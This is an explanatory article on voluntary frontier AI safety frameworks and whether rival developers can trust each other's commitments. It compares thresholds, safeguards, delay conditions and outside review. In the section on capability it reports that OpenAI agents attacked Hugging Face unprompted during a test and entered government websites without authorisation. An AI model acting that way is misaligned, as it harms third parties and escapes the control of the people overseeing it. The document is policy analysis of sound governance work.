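# Voluntary AI safety frameworks and trust between rival developers

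## What a safety framework is and why rivals would need to trust each other

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds very capable AI models states which dangerous abilities it tests for and which protections it will have in place before going further with a model that has them. Companies began publishing these policies in 2023, before any law required them to. Because the companies compete for customers, staff and investment, each has to consider what happens if it pauses to build protections while a competitor continues. Researchers, executives and critics disagree about whether the policies give competitors any good reason to trust one another to be cautious.

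Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, faced the problem in February 2026. It had trained what it calls a Mythos-class model, but its safeguards against cyberattacks using the model were not ready, and waiting would give competitors time to catch up. Anthropic let a few partners use the model for cyber defence and opened it to the public only in June, according to *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an account by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 of what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports the same four-month delay.

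Amodei described the sacrifice as "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. He was answering a critic and had reason to make it sound large. But the blogger thezvi, who considers Anthropic's safety culture inadequate, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company gave up a good deal through the choices Amodei listed in his defence. He suspects, though, that other considerations compelled several of those choices.

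### What a framework promises

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, or Google DeepMind. Anthropic calls its safety framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks mainly address severe harm rather than everyday faults such as wrong answers. The twelve policies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) most often address the dangers of AI helping with biological weapons, AI helping with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

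A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stated protections. OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry is fairly concrete. A model reaches it if it can give someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide.

Safeguards are the protections a developer applies to a model. Some secure the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Others limit who may use the model and for what, or monitor it for misuse.

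An if-then commitment combines these pieces: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay. In the Mythos case, X was skill at cyberattacks, Y was the set of defences that Anthropic had not finished, and the delay ran from February to June. Delay is the expensive part, and not every developer has committed to it in writing. Nine of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain conditions for stopping a release, and eight contain conditions for stopping development.

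### The pressure to go faster

A company with the best model can expect customers to prefer it and has more influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can do more than a follower to move others towards responsible practice, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that a company that races in order to set an example leads its competitors to race too.

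A newer advantage comes from using models to build models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its own next generation. If he is right, a developer with the better model this month uses it for next month's research, and its lead tends to grow. Anthropic has since said that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. During that time, the company does research without its best tool.

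Developers' leads are also short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a four-month wait can use up most or all of a lead.

Safeguards take time and staff away from other work. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, to improve its security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company was moving well over 100 people from teams that train and run models to security, alignment and monitoring, and had set up restricted computing environments to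 make its most sensitive weights harder to steal. In the prospectus for its stock market listing that autumn, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

How much any of this hurt Anthropic is debatable. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the period, and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay was reported. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the price is weak evidence either way. The losses are hard to measure because nobody can observe the lead Anthropic would otherwise have had.

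One developer's caution protects the public only until another developer releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards. Suppose developer A is five months ahead of developer B. A finishes a dangerous model in January, spends four months on safeguards and releases it in May. B finishes an equally dangerous model in June and releases it at once with no safeguards. Because A waited, nobody outside the two developers could misuse an unprotected model of that strength between January and June. From June onwards anyone can do so by using B's model, and A's safeguards can't prevent it. The delay also cuts A's head start in the market from five months to one.

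Those months have some value. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei credits the Mythos delay with giving many companies time to prepare for AI that can mount powerful cyberattacks. But the lasting level of risk depends on the least careful developer that can reach the frontier, and A has no direct control over that developer. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list corporate racing among the main drawbacks of governments mostly leaving AI companies alone, and they rate the risks of misuse and of losing control of AI under that approach as high. The ratings are their own judgement, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an eventual international halt.

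Waiting may set A back less than the example suggests if B relies on learning from A's models. B can, for instance, train on the outputs of a model that A has released, but not on those of a model that A has kept to itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without this kind of help. The effect is presumably much weaker if B does its own frontier research.

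### What trust means between rivals

A's best choice therefore depends partly on what it expects B to do. Trust here means believing that a rival will keep to its safeguards, and being confident enough to act on that belief. A trusts B if it would wait another month because it expects B to wait too, but not if it praises B's framework in public while shipping early in case B does.

Trust between rivals is different from public trust in a company. When the White House obtained promises from seven AI companies in 2023, it named three principles, safety, security and trust, and by trust it meant the public's confidence. A company can have plenty of that and still worry its competitors. Trust between rivals is also different from goodwill. One chief executive may dislike another and disagree with him about most things, but still expect him to hold back a dangerous model because an inspector,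 a law or self-interest will make him do so. Two executives who get along well may each suspect that the other's board will not let him wait.

A developer that reads a rival's framework can doubt that the rival intends to follow it, is able to follow it, or would keep following it under pressure. These doubts are easy to confuse, but each requires different evidence to resolve.

Doubt about intention is the suspicion that a rival never meant what it said. Anthropic attracts this suspicion partly because it talks about slowing down more than most developers do. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, November 2026) reported a group's claim that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate whom Amodei was answering in October, had listed $500 billion in computing deals and an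 in-house chip team among his reasons for asking what kind of company Anthropic was. Neither point proves bad faith. A developer can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still go fast until the others agree, which is roughly what one would expect given Amodei's call for industry-wide coordination. The doubt is hard to settle because an insincere company would look the same to a rival.

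A company may also intend to keep its commitments but lack the skill to do so. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei notes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". That decision is decent evidence that OpenAI intends to keep its commitments, and the events that led up to it are evidence of how hard that is. The same is true of the more than 18,000 security issues that Anthropic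 found and fixed in its own systems, according to Business Today. It is good that the company fixed them, but a competitor might reasonably ask how many remain.

Staying power means keeping a promise after it has become harder to keep. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and Scripps News describes the company as under pressure to hold to its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. A company can also change its promises. Calvin's list, which thezvi reproduces, includes the complaint that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop. The list also includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". A competitor might conclude from this remark that Anthropic will be cautious only while it is winning.

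Anthropic's six-week delay illustrates how much a rival can learn from a single act of restraint. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The objection is strong, although the same post grants that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and that something in the schedule probably did move. A competitor therefore has some reason to think that Anthropic gave something up in the autumn of 2026, but it has learned very little about whether the new safeguards work or what Anthropic would do if it fell behind.

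### From the first promises to December 2026

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, protect model weights and share safety findings with each other. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not explain how test results would affect a decision to release a model, and that it was unclear how much force such promises would have without legislation. Safety frameworks partly filled the first gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published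 one.

As of December 2026 there are more promises, and they are still largely voluntary, although California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Six companies have signed the White House Accord, a one-page agreement with the US president that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have signed a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed it, and that it is not yet clear how the signatories' commitments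 will be enforced. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch a joint standards body, without government oversight, around the turn of the year. Amodei, who has done as much as anyone to promote voluntary restraint, now argues that it is not enough and that the whole frontier industry needs legally binding standards.

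There are roughly three views on what the voluntary commitments are worth. The most hopeful is that public commitments build trust, because a developer that publishes its thresholds and then visibly makes sacrifices to honour them gives its rivals evidence of its sincerity and a reason to do the same. Sceptics reply that a promise outsiders can't check cannot support trust, since a company that intends to break its word can publish exactly the same document. Others think a developer's restraint must depend on what its rivals do, because a developer that slows down alone may give up its lead and leave the public hardly any safer.

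## What the frameworks require, step by step

Two developers' published safety frameworks can promise very different things. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, outlines three core areas: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance. METR's survey of twelve companies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, divides the same areas into nine elements. All twelve companies include safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven address the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it.

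Anthropic's latest known text is version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's is version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, but version 2 is still the latest known text. Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 when METR surveyed it in December 2025.

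The provisions differ in how tightly they bind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) firmly commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a rival can easily tell if it misses a deadline. The same policy includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Other provisions leave the decision to management. OpenAI, for example, promises not to deploy a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient. Rivals can rarely prove that a developer has judged this poorly.

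### Choosing which risks to cover

Most companies already have policies for ordinary harms, so a framework needs a rule for which risks it covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes four features of a suitable risk. The model must add danger beyond what tools such as search engines already provide. The harm must be very large, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a credible path to that harm, even if it is unlikely. The harm must also come quickly or be hard to reverse, which would leave little time to react.

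Developers use threat modelling, a method borrowed from cybersecurity, to look for such paths. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that brings down a financial market, and work backwards to the help an attacker would need from a model. They can also start with what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework covers a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. It separates "tracked" categories, for which OpenAI has established protections, from "research" categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. Version 2 dropped persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour, because OpenAI decided it did not meet the definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing, pointing out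 that the first version had described a critical level at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion from OpenAI and does cover harmful manipulation.

The table below compares the risks that seven developers cover. It follows METR's survey for every company except Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy.

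| Developer | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, with two thresholds | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "self-improvement" | Not a tracked category |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, within "advanced autonomy" | Within "advanced autonomy" |
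| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered cyber operations, but the threshold tables in versions 3.0 and 3.4 have no row for them. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, the same month Anthropic began holding back its Mythos-class model over the danger of cyberattacks. Anthropic made this sacrifice, its best known, without a written threshold that called for it. The decision reflects well on the company's intentions, but a competitor reading the policy could not have predicted the delay and has no written basis for expecting another.

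A rival can read the full list of covered risks but not the threat modelling behind it, so the rival has to guess whether a company left out a danger because the danger is small or because covering it would be expensive.

### Setting the thresholds

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually apply two tests in sequence. They first check whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if they released it without further protection. If it does, they check whether the model is acceptable with the protections in place. Meta gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of an enabling ability. Meta then rates the remaining risk as moderate, high or critical for the kind of release it plans. The kind of release matters because a company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over its safeguards.

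The developers' biological thresholds are similar but not identical. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns AI that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold, described earlier, also concerns novices. Google DeepMind asks whether a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to raise the expected harm at a severe scale. Microsoft grades models on four levels, from providing only public information to letting an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

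The frameworks differ more in what they compare the model with. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose that by next year several freely available models can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a company finishes another model that can do the same. The new model would cross the threshold against a 2021 baseline, but it might not under Meta's test, because the help is already available elsewhere.

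The Frontier Model Forum describes the trade-off between these approaches. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it can hold back a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards. A baseline that moves with the market avoids this problem but allows "risk creep", in which each company adds a little risk and justifies it by citing the others. A fixed baseline is better for rivals trying to trust each other, because if one developer's threshold moves with what a rival releases, the rival can't tell from the framework's text alone what that developer will do next year.

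In version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, a model reached the higher biological threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, a model reaches it if it could replace one of the world's leading specialists, a group of perhaps a few hundred people, in developing a novel weapon capable of damage comparable to COVID-19's. The new threshold requires less damage but much rarer expertise, so it isn't obvious whether it is easier or harder to reach.

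The threshold for automated AI research is the most complicated. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled its pace, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means achieving two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, the company uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two such years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a doubled pace means a gain of about 81-fold in a single year. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

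In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this threshold is not crossed when AI assistance only offsets a slowdown in progress from other sources. For example, if progress from other sources slowed by half and AI exactly made up the loss, progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that this balance might persist without producing runaway acceleration. The reasoning is defensible, but it means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI systems for research without triggering its main protection against them.

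Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the safety document concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. A rival can learn from them that Anthropic expects to progress much faster, but not which measurements persuaded it.

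### Testing and its timing

A threshold is useful only if the developer finds out when a model has reached it. Companies typically test during training, before deployment and again afterward. They also need to draw out a model's full abilities, because a model can fail a test only through the testers' poor handling. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts, both of which an attacker would probably try.

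Anthropic originally set precise rules on testing. It committed to testing every three months, using tests that would detect a dangerous ability well before a model reached it. Its history of the policy records that one round of evaluations finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that the delay did little harm and had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. It also stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was still far from the threshold. This was reasonable because tests go out of date quickly. But it made breaches harder for outsiders to identify, since they can recognise a missed deadline but would struggle to judge whether a positive case was too weak.

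The main deadlines in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework are for publication. Besides its regular risk reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. The 30-day limit is firm, but Anthropic chooses when to make the determination that starts it.

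xAI relies more on numbers. It sets out quantitative thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize", which makes its standards easier for a competitor to understand but does not oblige xAI to apply them. METR's survey also lists xAI among the companies with no stated testing schedule and no undertaking to elicit a model's full abilities. A low score on a public benchmark says little if nobody tried hard to get a high one.

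Rivals can run their own tests on any model a competitor has released, but they usually can't test the version without safeguards or a model the competitor uses only internally. Those versions matter most for automated research.

### Securing the model's weights

Protecting model weights involves controls on both people and machines. In 2024, Anthropic listed measures that included requiring several people to authorise access, checking every piece of outside software, and planting fake weights to detect intruders. The list was a plan rather than a binding commitment. Openness about such measures has limits, since a decoy is less useful once a thief knows where it is.

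The firm commitment in Anthropic's current policy is to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 standard, a set of security measures and misuse controls already in place. Since May 2025, that standard has not required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so theft by a few skilled employees would not change the risk much.

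For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. SL4 is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic's table lists this under recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. The neighbouring column lists its own plan, which is to do ambitious security research and log all critical development work so that AI can search the logs for threats.

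OpenAI applies its security rule earlier in a model's life. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI requires appropriate security controls during development, as well as safeguards before deployment. The early controls matter because someone can steal an unreleased model.

Anthropic suggests in one sentence of its recommendations that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Such trust would save money, since companies could build their defences only against outsiders. But security is among the hardest things for a competitor to verify. An absence of reported thefts could mean that the defences work, that nobody has attacked, or that the company hasn't noticed a theft.

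### Safeguards on deployment

Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. Anthropic's consist largely of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's original design combined these with limits on who could use the model, a slower review of past conversations, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. Anthropic can exempt trusted users, such as a vaccine researcher who needs answers that the company would refuse to a stranger.

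For both chemical and biological thresholds, the standard Anthropic recommends for safeguards is a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It expects to meet this standard continuously at the lower threshold but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. Amazon asks whether its safeguards appropriately reduce the risk, for instance by preventing malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability.

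The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises version 2 for clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that OpenAI states no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claims that the update strengthened the requirements for sufficiently minimising a risk. They may both be right, because a company can give its staff better instructions on what to check without specifying how sure they must be before they approve a release.

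In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological safety classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The company had built an automated attacker and compared the results with those of bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have publicly failed to meet it, which counts in the company's favour, but Anthropic judged and reported the result itself.

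Safeguards against misuse are the easiest part of a framework for a competitor to check. The competitor's staff can open an account and try to misuse the product. If they get dangerous help within an hour, the safeguards are weak, whatever the developer wrote in its policy. If they fail, they learn less, because a more skilled attacker might succeed and trusted customers may be using a less restricted version.

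### Conditions for delay

The companies promise to stop at different stages. According to METR's survey, Amazon and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but not development. Either company could therefore keep training a dangerous model, and perhaps use it internally, without breaking its commitment to halt. Meta's framework goes further, committing the company to stop development if a model reaches the framework's critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk.

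OpenAI's framework sets two levels, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI may not release a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. At Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never intends to release the model. Both rules are written as firm requirements, but management decides whether a model has reached either level and whether the safeguards suffice.

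Anthropic's position has changed most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in earlier versions of its framework to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, its firm commitments to delay have depended on how far ahead it is and what its competitors do. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision to management.

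Anthropic has since gone beyond these rules with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days when he announced the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company may lengthen it. Competitors know how long the wait is supposed to be, but they would need access to Anthropic's internal records to check when a model finished training and when researchers began to use it.

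### Who decides inside the company

Frameworks also assign responsibility. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy and interprets it where it is unclear. That officer and the chief executive, who is also in charge of the company's commercial success, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of the board. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already create much of the danger.

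At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind each threshold. Its staff prepare one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the company bases its approval decisions on both.

Employees provide another check. Anthropic must let them report possible violations anonymously and offer a way to report that bypasses the Responsible Scaling Officer. It must also share the complete version of each Risk Report with at least 200 staff. Until July 2026 it shared this version with everyone who had regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because some of the information had become too sensitive. The policy also bars contracts that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

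Competitors cannot watch these meetings, but they may hear about them from researchers who attended and later changed jobs. A promise not to silence former staff is therefore more useful to a rival than an organisation chart, although the information comes slowly and only if someone is willing to speak.

### Publication

Anthropic's most detailed public promise is to publish Risk Reports. Each report must describe the dangers the company considered, the test results, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk and disclose noteworthy cases in which the company departed from safeguards it had previously described. If Anthropic defends a decision partly by pointing to the danger from other developers, it must publish its comparison with them. OpenAI's equivalents are its reports on capabilities and safeguards.

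A competitor could learn a great deal from these reports, but companies remove parts of them. Anthropic may redact text for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. Since July 2026, it has had to disclose every redaction and try to give a brief reason.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might also help others go faster. The second reason is legitimate, because the evidence about research methods that would make Anthropic's account most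 convincing to a competitor would also help that competitor to race.

### Outside review

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete copy of the report, including material withheld from the public, within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with the report's conclusions or redactions.

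Anthropic's November announcement exposes a gap in this rule. The company determined that it had met the research threshold based on future models and its overall pace, but the duty to seek review applies to a report on a particular model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below it, so the company could argue that the announcement alone did not trigger the duty. The gap may not matter in practice, because Anthropic had already invited outsiders in by then, though it could withdraw that invitation.

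METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of the results of such access. METR received a private version of the August report along with extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR kept the right to reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This protects readers against undisclosed redactions, although they still have to take METR's word for the missing evidence.

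The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it assessed. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the review might already have been out of date when competitors read it. Permanent reviewers could shorten the delay. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees. Separately, the policy requires a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The third party does not judge whether the result was safe.

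### Revising the framework

Every company in METR's survey reserves the right to change its policy. This is sensible, because the first frameworks dealt with abilities that no model yet had. But it also means a rival is trusting the company's future decisions as well as its current policy.

Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes added checks, such as giving the trust power to request an outside review, while others redefined the thresholds. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes a log of the differences, so competitors can see what changed. However, it only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a rival could get no advance notice that a safeguard was becoming optional. A notice period of even a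 month or two would give competitors time to object or adjust their own plans.

OpenAI has revised its framework much less often, which makes it more predictable on paper. But the version tested by the events of 2026 dated from April 2025, and some of its most important terms had never been applied to a real case.

### OpenAI's cyber levels, from High to Critical

During 2026, OpenAI's models moved from one of the company's cyber capability levels to the next in about seven months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at High if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. To reach Critical, a model with suitable tools must be able to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended,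 important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Phrases such as "reasonably" well defended leave a lot to the assessor's judgment, and the critic who reviewed version 2 was already worried about the thresholds, "especially for cyber". OpenAI has dealt with this uncertainty by taking precautions before it was sure they were needed. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, it said in the system card that it was treating a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Under the framework, this classification required safeguards before release and security controls during development.

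On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days that showed significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. Because Critical calls for safeguards during development, the possibility alone affected work inside the company. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

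On 1 September, *Path to Astra* identified GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI thus released a Critical-level model after deciding that it was safe enough to give different customers different abilities.

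A competitor could follow much of this from outside by comparing the dates and labels with the published definitions and trying to make the public model help with an attack. It could not repeat the internal evaluations on the unrestricted model or find out how close the decision was. The Critical label also has some commercial value, because it signals to customers and investors that the model is extremely capable. Competitors would therefore learn more about OpenAI's caution from how long it kept the strongest abilities restricted than from the announcement.

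## Why so many developers adopted frameworks, and how law came in

Companies adopted safety frameworks at an uneven pace, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Anthropic was first, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published on 17 May 2024, four days before a government summit on AI safety opened in Seoul. Two smaller developers, Naver of South Korea and Magic of the United States, published in mid-2024. Five more published around the time of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

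| When | New frameworks | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024, days before the Seoul summit | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Mid-2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 |
| February 2025, around the Paris summit | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10 |
| By December 2025 | Cohere, Nvidia | 12 |

The Paris row follows the list that Wildeford compiled at the summit and gives in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. xAI's document was still a draft then.

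### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The sixteen companies that signed were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Their central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This promise goes further than some of the frameworks that followed. Amazon and xAI both signed, but neither company's framework has conditions for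 halting development.

The commitments left most of the details to the companies. Each chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". A company could withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially valuable information, though it was still supposed to share it with trusted bodies such as its government. Nobody was assigned to check the frameworks, and there was no penalty for missing the deadline.

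At least nine of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul had published a framework or a draft by the time of the Paris summit. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed after the summit in Seoul. All twelve companies in METR's December 2025 survey were signatories. The other eight signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese companies.

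### Why the practice spread

Government requests explain the timing best. Frameworks appeared shortly before government deadlines, and companies that no government approached stayed out, as expected if companies published because governments asked them to. The second pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments presumably invited companies they expected to agree. The requests also had little effect on reluctant companies. Six of the original sixteen companies were still missing from METR's survey ten months after the deadline.

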